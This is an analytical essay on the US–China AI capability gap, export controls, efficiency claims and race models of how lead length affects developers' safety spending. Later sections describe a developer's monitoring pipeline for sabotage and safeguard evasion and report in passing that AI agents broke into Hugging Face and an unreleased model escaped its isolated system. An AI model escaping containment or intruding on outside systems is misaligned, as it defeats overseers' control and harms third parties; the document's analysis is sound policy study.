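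The three working buildings at Horinger probably hold the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Yet 81,000 H100s running at a third of their top speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, some 60 times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Huawei's chips would probably do less, because the connections between them are slower than Nvidia's. Still, the calculation supports an argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that controls constrain a whole industry more than any single training run. An industry short of chips can still train one leading model, but it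 can't train many or serve the whole market.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's estimate of an average lag of seven months since 2023 comes from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For example, DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in March 2025, so it was eight months behind. This estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI gives V3.2 a range of 141.0 to 147.2, and the best score was rising by about 14 points a year in the period, so the range covers about five months of progress.

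Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. This is a less direct measure of the gap between China and America because it compares open models with closed ones, though Chinese companies dominate the open-weight field.

A shorter lag need not reflect a smaller gap in ability, because the best score is now rising faster. The average gap in score over the same months was eight points, and at 14 points a year the leader would need seven months to gain that much. But the best score rose by 20 points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and at that pace eight points take less than five months. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz puts Moonshot's model at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a best guess of six, and adds that "the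 months are denser now".

DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind American models, about the usual gap in CAISI's tests. The model came close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 32% to 71% on a set of hard hacking challenges.

CAISI has not published a general evaluation of Kimi K3, but in July it tested the model's hacking ability with its British counterpart, AISI. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, so the six-month figure that Chris McGuire attributed to it was presumably inferred from its charts. The agencies tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an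 average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

K3's results elsewhere were very uneven. It came first in Arena's ranking of models that write the visible parts of websites, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the usual scale for such rankings, that lead means voters prefer K3 to Fable 5 about 57% of the time. But The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39% of the research-level problems on the hardest level of FrontierMath, while some American models solved close to 90%.

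This unevenness explains some of the more dramatic estimates. A few days after K3's release, Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) said the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, makes another of the models it discusses. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months. A lag that short is plausible for popularity or for building web pages, but not for general ability. On broad tests, six to eight months is a better estimate, close to the six to nine months that Hoover Institution's *America and China* gave in November.

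### The case that scarcity made China efficient

Petrovic and Azhar compare Chinese developers to Toyota after the Second World War. Steel and capital were scarce in Japan, so Toyota learned to make cars with less of both and eventually beat American carmakers on cost and quality. By this analogy, export controls forced Chinese developers to learn to build models with less compute.

Their best example is a change to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to all the earlier ones. As a model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for every earlier token in each of many parallel units called heads. With long texts, this store fills much of a chip's memory and limits how many customers the chip can serve. In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores one short, compressed list for each token and recovers the keys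 and values from it. This shrank the store by more than 93%, and the model also improved. Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group have since adopted the method.

Chinese developers have also reduced the amount of calculation their models need. The analyst Brendan Burke says they found ways to cut the calculations in attention by a factor of ten by concentrating on the most relevant tokens (Osmonbekov 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). DeepSeek's V4-Flash stores its numbers in a mix of four-bit and eight-bit precision and needs about a tenth of its predecessor's memory to run. Kumar and Sahu describe the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek also used in V3, as another way to compensate for weaker chips.

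According to Petrovic and Azhar, several developers accept a change to their methods only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. Four such changes would double efficiency if the gains multiply. A gain at one company also soon reaches the others. Petrovic and Azhar conclude that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much ability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

These methods clearly work, but it is less clear that the controls produced them. Google was using mixture-of-experts designs before 2022. American developers are short of compute too, and Petrovic and Azhar themselves report that Microsoft and Anthropic have lost revenue because of the shortage. A company that is already using all its chips benefits from a 20% saving in compute whether it owns ten thousand chips or a million.

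The shortage may even have made Chinese methods worse than they would otherwise be. Researchers who met Petrovic and Azhar pointed out that less compute means fewer experiments.

Many of the savings also apply mainly to running models. Compressing the key-value cache doesn't directly do much to reduce the compute needed for pretraining, so it can't explain why a model pretrained with little compute scores well. It helps more with reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate a huge number of attempts.

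### Testing the claim of four to seven times

The figure of four to seven comes from comparing the expected lag of Chinese models with their actual lag. By late 2025 China had about as much AI compute as America had two years earlier. Half of it may have gone to serving customers, which would leave about as much for training as American developers had in mid-2023. Petrovic and Azhar therefore expected Chinese models to be at least two years behind. The actual lag was six to eight months, and they attribute the difference to Chinese efficiency.

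The weakness is in the expectation, which treats training efficiency as roughly constant over time. If methods improve everywhere, a developer with 2023's compute and 2025's methods will build a much better model than anyone could in 2023. The lag formula from the beginning, $L = \ln k / \ln g$, allows for this. It also gives the extra efficiency *e* that a follower needs to achieve a lag of *L* years when it has *k* times less compute:

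$$e = \frac{k}{g^{L}}$$

The table applies this to an eightfold compute gap. Compute grows fourfold a year in every row. The first row includes no gains in algorithmic efficiency, and the other rows add gains of threefold and tenfold a year.

| Leader's effective compute, growth per year (*g*) | Lag with no extra efficiency | Extra efficiency for an eight-month lag | Extra efficiency for a six-month lag |
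|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 18 months | 3.2× | 4.0× |
| 12× | 10 months | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| 40× | 7 months | 0.7× | 1.3× |

The first row, which assumes that methods do not improve, nearly reproduces the claimed factor of about four to seven. If half of China's chips are used to serve customers, the gap in training compute is sixteenfold, and the extra efficiency in that row is 6.3 to 8.

Most of Chinese developers' apparent efficiency advantage disappears once the calculation includes a realistic rate of improvement in methods. At 12-fold growth, they would need to be about twice as efficient as American developers to explain the lag. At 40-fold growth, an eight-month lag would mean they are less efficient. Chinese developers may therefore be only six to eight months behind without being unusually efficient.

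This doesn't rule it out, though, because the true ratio could be higher or lower than eight. American developers also use chips to serve customers, so a ratio of 16 is probably too high for training. But China divides its compute among many more companies, so the gap between the largest developers could be wider than the gap between the countries. If the ratio were 16 and growth were 12-fold, the extra efficiency would be three- to fivefold.

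Trends over time seem at first to favour the scarcity reading. If the compute gap grew from threefold to eightfold after 2023, and the lag grows with the logarithm of that gap, the lag should have almost doubled (ln 8 is 1.9 times ln 3). It didn't, and Kumar and Sahu infer that the hardware advantage isn't producing better models.

But progress also sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. If each point represents the same proportional increase in effective compute, the exponential growth rate of effective compute rose 2.3-fold, which would have more than cancelled the effect of the larger gap. Chinese companies also started late and had to build teams and collect data after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they would probably have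 gained some ground in 2023 and 2024 under any chip policy.

### Comparing models with similar training compute

A more direct test is to compare individual models for which Epoch AI estimates both training compute and ability. These four came out within a few weeks of each other in summer 2025.

| Model | Developer | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (speculative) | 150.0 |
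| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 139.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 138.5 |

Alibaba's model used about a fourteenth of GPT-5's compute and scored 4.7 points lower. At 14 points a year, that gap is about four months of progress, which is equivalent to 2.3 times the compute at 12-fold annual growth or 3.5 times at 40-fold. Dividing the 14-fold difference in compute by these figures makes Alibaba four to six times as efficient as OpenAI by this measure, in line with Petrovic and Azhar's claim.

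The same calculation gives only one to two and a half times for DeepSeek, and almost the same for OpenAI's small open-weight model. If scarcity had made Chinese developers efficient in general, DeepSeek, the usual example of this effect, should have done better. Differences between companies look larger than the difference between countries. The earlier study of developers' "secret sauce" found the same pattern in models up to March 2025, with Alibaba well ahead of DeepSeek in efficiency.

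These are only four models, and the error ranges are wide. Alibaba's score could be three points lower, and OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-5's training compute.

### Other explanations for a short lag

Counting smuggled chips is probably the largest correction to the compute gap. Feith cites an independent estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. If the eightfold ratio excludes smuggled chips, the real ratio is about 5.3, and the predicted lag at 12-fold growth falls from ten months to eight. That would account for CAISI's estimate without any extra efficiency.

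Rented chips matter even more from 2026 on. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, Chinese companies had remote access to foreign chips equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, and this was on course to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A count of chips inside China excludes these chips, including those in Thailand that the White House says Moonshot used to train K3.

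Stockpiles delayed the effect of the controls. Chinese companies could buy H800s legally until October 2023. Kumar and Sahu note that DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on stockpiled H800s and may also have used some for V4. R1 therefore showed what an efficient developer could do with chips nearly as good as the best American ones, but it was weak evidence of what Chinese developers could do without such chips.

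Distillation shortens the lag by making up for some of the missing training compute, and it would look like an efficiency gain in any of the calculations above.

Training towards the tests could have a similar effect. CAISI's lag for V4 Pro is six months longer than the lag on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. Six months of progress is equivalent to 3.5 times the compute at 12-fold annual growth, and 6.3 times at 40-fold. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change the result by about as much as the efficiency advantage that Petrovic and Azhar claim.

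Chinese companies also have less money to spend on AI, so the controls caused only part of the compute gap. Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion for American ones. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, as Chan told Congress, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought more and better chips, but probably not as many as their American rivals.

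### The case that controls hold China back

Supporters of the controls expect their effect to grow. Feith argues that the gap between Chinese and American chips is growing, from a factor of five to eight now to as much as 17 by 2027, while frontier AI increasingly rewards scale. An important part of the reason is that since 2019 the Netherlands has kept its most advanced chipmaking machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. Without them, only about 20% of the chips work when China's leading factory uses the process it needs for the next generation, according to Kumar and Sahu.

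Anthropic has argued that export controls could keep American models 12 to 24 months ahead and that the lead might keep growing, according to the introduction to Huxiu's translation. Under the lag formula, if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a 12-month lag requires a 12-fold gap in effective compute and a 24-month lag requires a 144-fold gap. At 40-fold growth, the gaps would have to be 40-fold and 1,600-fold.

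The lower end of Anthropic's range is possible if China has to rely on Huawei. Chip sales grow so fast that new chips soon outnumber old ones, so the compute gap would approach the production gap within a few years. With a ratio of 25, the lag would be 10 to 16 months. With the Institute for Progress's ratios, it would be 12 to 23 months. Other Chinese chipmakers would shorten the lag somewhat, and smuggling or distillation would shorten it further.

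So the controls could matter much more in the future than they have so far. Asia Society argues that denying compute doesn't preserve a lead, because China's lag shrank while Washington steadily tightened the rules. But Washington spent much of 2025 loosening them, and Chinese companies could get American chips in several other ways. The record shows that leaky controls did not produce a long lead, but it provides little evidence about what tight controls would do.

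Feith's own evidence that the controls work has a similar problem. He points out that Chinese executives complain about shortages and that Chinese buyers take great risks to smuggle chips. This proves that chips are scarce and valuable in China. The complaints also suggest, but do not prove, that Chinese models would be much better with more chips.

### What the November 2026 rule should show

The new rule is a better test than the earlier ones because it targets a large and fairly well-known amount of compute. If smuggled chips made up a third of Chinese compute at the end of 2025, China had about two million H100-equivalents in total. Rented chips would add roughly another million. Losing all the rented chips would cut China's compute by about a third and make the gap with America 1.5 times as large.

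If controls hold China back, the lag should then grow by about two months at 12-fold growth, or a little over one month at 40-fold. By the end of 2027, when rented chips might otherwise have supplied half of China's compute, the lag would grow by two to three months. Chinese developers would probably also release large models less often. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips.

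If scarcity makes developers more efficient, the first effect should be the same, because better methods take time to develop. After about a year, however, Chinese models should start to score higher than American open-weight models of the same date trained with the same amount of compute. To make up for the lost chips completely, Chinese developers would need to improve their efficiency relative to American developers by a factor of 1.5, rising to 2 by the end of 2027.

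Effects of this size are hard to detect. The uncertainty in a single model's score is equivalent to several months of progress, so researchers would have to average over many models. An effect is also unlikely to appear before mid-2027, because developers will first release models they trained before the rule. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months, but the rule took effect in late November, so it can't have caused a lag measured that month.

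Two other changes could each lengthen the lag in 2027 even if the rule on rented chips had no effect, which will make the result harder to interpret. American companies and the US government have moved against distillation and smuggling, as Parekh describes, and AI has sped up research at Anthropic and perhaps at its American rivals.

Comparing Chinese companies would separate these causes better than comparing China with America. All Chinese developers face the same crackdown on distillation and the same faster American frontier, but only some depend on chips rented abroad. If Moonshot and other heavy renters fall behind developers that train mostly at home, the loss of chips is the likely reason. If the renters keep up and their models need less training compute than models trained at home, that would be the first good evidence that scarcity itself makes developers more efficient. The comparison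 would fail if the renters bought domestic or smuggled chips instead, so researchers would also need estimates of the compute behind each model.

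## What a shorter or longer lead does to safety margins

A developer that is months ahead of its nearest rival can hold a model back, test it for longer or divert compute to safety work, and still be first. Its safety margin is the time, money and compute it can spend this way without losing its lead. On broad tests, Chinese models are about six to eight months behind American ones, a gap longer than any delay American developers have accepted so far. But American companies also compete with each other, and their leads over one another are much shorter.

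### Spending a lead

Developers and officials proposed or accepted several delays in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

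Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on later ones. Parekh notes that Dario Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

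The table compares these delays with three leads. In the earlier example of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the lead is 11 months if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and 7.5 months if it grows tenfold. The third lead, three months, is about how long Google took to overtake GPT-5.

| Delay | Length | Share of an 11-month lead | Share of a 7.5-month lead | Share of a 3-month lead |
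|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, or Anthropic's wait before using a new model in research | 14 days | 4% | 6% | 15% |
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days | 9% | 13% | 33% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | 13% | 18% | 46% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60–90 days | 18–27% | 26–39% | 66–99% |

Some of these delays reduce the lead by less than their full length. The government can examine a model while the developer finishes its own tests, and Anthropic's researchers can keep using older models during the 14 days. Holding back a finished model also reduces the lead less than delaying training does, because the developer can start on the next model and rivals can't distill a model they can't query.

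Even waits that recur with every model may add up to little time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The 14-day waits would then total 12 weeks, and Häggström considers the promise wholly inadequate.

An American company that waits alone can be overtaken by a domestic rival within three months. If all American developers wait equally long, their ranking stays the same and only foreign developers gain on them. A rule that applies to all of them therefore lets them use their longer lead over China to wait, which no company can safely do alone.

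Safety work can take compute instead of time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the inference it monitors. Suppose, as an upper limit, that this overhead applied to all of a developer's compute and so cut its effective compute by a factor of 1.2. At 12-fold yearly growth, the developer would need 27 days to make up the loss, and at 40-fold growth, 18 days. For a leader with *k* times the follower's effective compute, the share of the lead that it gives up is

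$$\frac{\ln 1.2/\ln g}{\ln k/\ln g} = \frac{\ln 1.2}{\ln k}$$

With a tenfold advantage, the monitoring uses 8% of the lead however fast methods improve, because the growth rate *g* cancels. A 30-day wait uses 9% of the lead at 12-fold growth and 13% at 40-fold. Efficiency gains that both sides share therefore increase the fraction of the lead used by safety work that takes a fixed number of days, but not by work that takes a fixed share of compute.

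### How much safety a leader chooses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much of its lead a rational developer would give up for safety. In the model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

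A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

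$$s - \Delta \le s(1-e), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the second team. That level is the lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), or 1 if the lead is larger than enmity. With enmity at 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If efficiency gains halve the lead to 0.2, it chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

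In this model, one unit of capability is the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If precautions mainly take time, Δ is the lead divided by the time full precautions would take. The table applies this to the two leads from the earlier example, with enmity set to 1.

| Time that full precautions take | Chance of disaster with an 11-month lead | Chance of disaster with a 7.5-month lead |
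|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 8% | 38% |
| 24 months | 54% | 69% |
| 5 years | 82% | 88% |

These percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts. A shorter lead appears to do the most harm when full precautions take about as long as the lead. Either lead allows full safety if those precautions take six months, but both fall far short of it if they take five years. Enmity also matters, since at *e* = 0.5 both leads would allow full safety in the 12-month row.

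Experts disagree about which row is realistic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland reads Amodei as believing a slowdown within the United States could be enough. If Lifland is right, the effect of efficiency gains on the lead matters little, because even the longer lead would be much too short.

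### Closer rivals and more of them

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when nobody has fixed the lead in advance. They assume that each of *n* teams draws its capability at random between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. A small $\mu$ means that the teams differ little compared with what they could gain by cutting corners. The average gap between the top two is $\mu/(n+1)$, and when $\mu$ is smaller than *e*, the chance of disaster is

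$$P = 1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$$

For larger values of $\mu$ the formula has an extra term, because some leads are then long enough for full safety. The table gives the results at *e* = 1.

| Range of capabilities ($\mu$) | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 45% |
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 92% |

With two teams and a range $\mu$ of 2, halving the differences between them raises the risk from 42% to 67%. Adding three more teams instead has the same effect. The risk depends only on the ratio of $\mu$ to the enmity *e*, so halving the differences also raises the risk as much as doubling the enmity.

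Cheaper training probably adds fewer serious competitors than is implied by the model, where a new team is as likely to be the best as any other. In practice, a developer that can just afford to reproduce last year's AI model starts far behind. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends only on the second-best team, so it would change if one new competitor appeared near the top but not if a hundred appeared a year behind.

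More teams can even lower the risk if each knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This happens because only teams that know they are weak take risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

### When compute gets cheaper

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as a matter of luck. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy compute and choose how to divide it. The model is useful here because an efficiency gain resembles a fall in the price of compute. A developer puts $X_p$ units into performance *p* and $X_s$ units into safety *s*:

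$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here *s* is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, while *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its performance as a share of all developers' combined performance.

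Suppose compute gets cheaper and a developer buys *c* times as much for both purposes. Substituting the formula for *p* into the one for *s* shows that the odds change by a factor of

$$c^{\,\alpha - \theta\beta}$$

Cheaper compute therefore lowers safety if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$ and raises it if $\theta < \alpha/\beta$. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds when two identical developers respond to each other's choices. They checked this numerically for many parameter values but did not prove it.

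For example, suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and the price of compute falls by three quarters, so developers buy four times as much for each purpose. If the odds of avoiding disaster start at 9 to 1 (a 90% chance), they rise to 12.7 to 1 (93%) when $\theta$ is 0.5, stay the same when $\theta$ is 1, and fall to 6.4 to 1 (86%) when $\theta$ is 1.5.

Cheaper hardware acts exactly like a price cut, because it helps safety work as much as anything else. Better training methods may improve only performance. If they make performance compute four times as effective while safety compute stays the same, then at $\theta$ = 1 the odds of avoiding disaster fall by half, to 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance. In this example, developers would have to quadruple their safety compute to restore the original odds. Algorithmic progress is therefore more dangerous in this model than cheaper chips, unless researchers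 find better safety methods just as quickly.

Nobody has measured $\theta$ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which, at larger model sizes, training models to be harmless worked about as well as training them to be helpful. This suggests that $\theta$ was low at the time. But getting a model to give users harmless answers is easier than controlling an AI agent that can attack networks. OpenAI says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities, and it now requires stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training. That makes a positive $\theta$ likely, but doesn't show that $\theta$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$.

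The model also covers efficiency gains that only one developer gets. If that developer's compute becomes cheap enough, its rivals can't compete and it can spend freely on safety, so the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%. A small advantage can instead lower that chance, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues warn against applying intuitions about extreme cases to moderate ones.

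This warning applies to scale-dependent innovations, which help the leader more than the follower. When $\theta$ is high, helping only the more productive developer is safer than helping both equally, but helping neither is safest. Policies that lengthen the American lead by a month or two could therefore raise the risk even if a lead of several years would lower it. The model has no new entrants, so it can't show how cheap compute affects the number of competitors.

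### What the models leave out

In both models, a developer gives up some performance to gain safety. OpenAI's experience partly supports this assumption. The company says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it did much of that work after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so weak safeguards also caused delays. Jensen and colleagues allow for products that must be safe to sell, such as self-driving cars, by giving $\theta$ a low or negative value. A developer has a selfish reason to prevent early failures that hurt its own business, but less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that might come only after it has won.

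In the models, one winner also takes the whole prize. In today's market, a company that is second or even seven months behind can earn billions of dollars. If leads are temporary, as Abiri argues, winning one round is not worth much extra risk. The pressure to take risks returns if developers think self-improving AI will make some lead permanent, and Anthropic has told investors something close to this. Developers' conduct may depend more on what they believe about the prize than on whether they are right.

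*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues also consider the case in which every developer can. That case seems more realistic for misuse, since a follower can release a dangerous model months after the leader has released a safe one. A long lead then gives the leader time to prepare defences, but no control over the follower's precautions.

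Disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a range of 2, the chance of disaster is 42% if all capabilities are public and 33% if each team knows only its own. It is zero if neither team knows even its own, because a team that doesn't know its position gains too little by skimping on safety. Real developers are between the first two cases, because they can test one another's released models but not those in internal use.

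This result is not a good argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Jensen and colleagues cite later work in which publishing capabilities lowers the risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. The effect of better information therefore depends on these conditions, which neither paper measures.

### Cheaper safety work

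Efficiency gains also reduce the cost of safety work. OpenAI's monitoring begins with small detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every token. Anything suspicious goes to larger automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to evade safeguards. Both stages use compute, so methods that make models cheaper to run should make the monitoring cheaper too.

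Cheaper training also lets a developer make more trial runs. OpenAI has put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trains smaller models and checks how they behave. If small runs cost a quarter as much, the company could test four times as many variations for the same money. OpenAI also expects models to soon do most of its security work, so more of that work would depend on compute.

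Developers usually spend the savings from efficiency gains on stronger models, which need more monitoring. If monitoring takes 20% of inference compute, it takes that share whether compute is cheap or expensive, so lower prices don't by themselves free a larger share for safety.

Some tasks also depend on people. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to decide whether a serious alert is false, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. After the break-in, employees reviewed research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Cheaper chips would not have made that review much faster. As efficiency gains shorten the lead, the parts of safety work that depend on people become the main constraint, and automating them matters more than lowering their cost.

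### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for rivals' behaviour in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

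In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that before lowering its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and assess whether it meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

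Anthropic's promises have weakened more. According to PC Gamer, its original 2023 policy required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with promises that depend on its competitors.

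Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) covers three situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed those safeguards, delaying development if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but won't necessarily delay development.

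None of these promises requires a delay when a close competitor proceeds without safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but doesn't commit to it. Its promise for when it is ahead closely resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader slows down for safety as much as its lead allows, but no more.

Efficiency gains would make OpenAI's clause more likely to apply and Anthropic's strictest promise less likely to. OpenAI's clause depends on a fixed level of risk, and the access effect means more developers can afford to build a high-risk system. Anthropic's promise depends on its lead over every competitor, so it will be triggered less often when followers catch up faster.

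There is direct evidence that competition contributed to Anthropic's policy change. The policy describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new commitments make the link to competition explicit, although a company might prefer to blame its rivals for a decision it wanted anyway. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it changed its policy in anticipation of reckless competitors.

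Critics disagree about how bad the change is. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would be a race to the bottom in commitments, even if no developer had yet cut its precautions.

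### Pauses despite close rivals

Both companies nevertheless slowed down in 2026, when neither had a comfortable lead over the other. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI acted after an unreleased model escaped the isolated system it was running in. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause weakened its competitive position.

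Anthropic says it delayed pretraining mainly to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, not because of any particular incident. It had argued in its policy that pausing unilaterally might make the world less safe, yet it accepted a delay of at least six weeks without a formal agreement that others would do the same.

A simple race model does not predict the six-week delay, because in it two nearly equal competitors should spend almost nothing on safety. The companies may care more about disasters, or less about losing, than the model assumes. They may also expect a serious failure to drive away customers or bring stricter regulation. The delay is short enough that all these explanations are plausible.

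The companies may also have expected others to slow down. In September Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing development alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The same month Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow their progress so work on preventing risks could keep up. Neither statement was binding, but each gave the other company some reason to think it would lose less by waiting.

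Competition with China limits how far American developers can slow down. Lifland quotes Amodei as opposing a full pause partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. A seven-month lead gives American developers room to slow down, but opponents of a long pause can also use it to estimate when China might catch up.

### Has testing become shorter?

There is less evidence on testing time than on policies. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A closer race would explain this, but so would better tools, since OpenAI was relying more on automated tests by then. It did so partly to speed up product development, so some commercial pressure is likely. The claim that this pressure made the reviews less thorough remains unproven.

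Anthropic changed its testing schedule in 2024 for a different reason. Its original policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements from post-training. Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, so it lengthened the interval to six months. The stated purpose was to test better, and the policy does not mention competition, though less frequent testing looks like a weaker safeguard.

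The 2024 policy also required an assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. That growth takes almost seven months at a rate of 12-fold a year, but only four and a half at 40-fold. If efficiency improves faster, assessments under such a rule come due sooner and teams again have less time for each one, so a developer could comply on schedule and still test less thoroughly.

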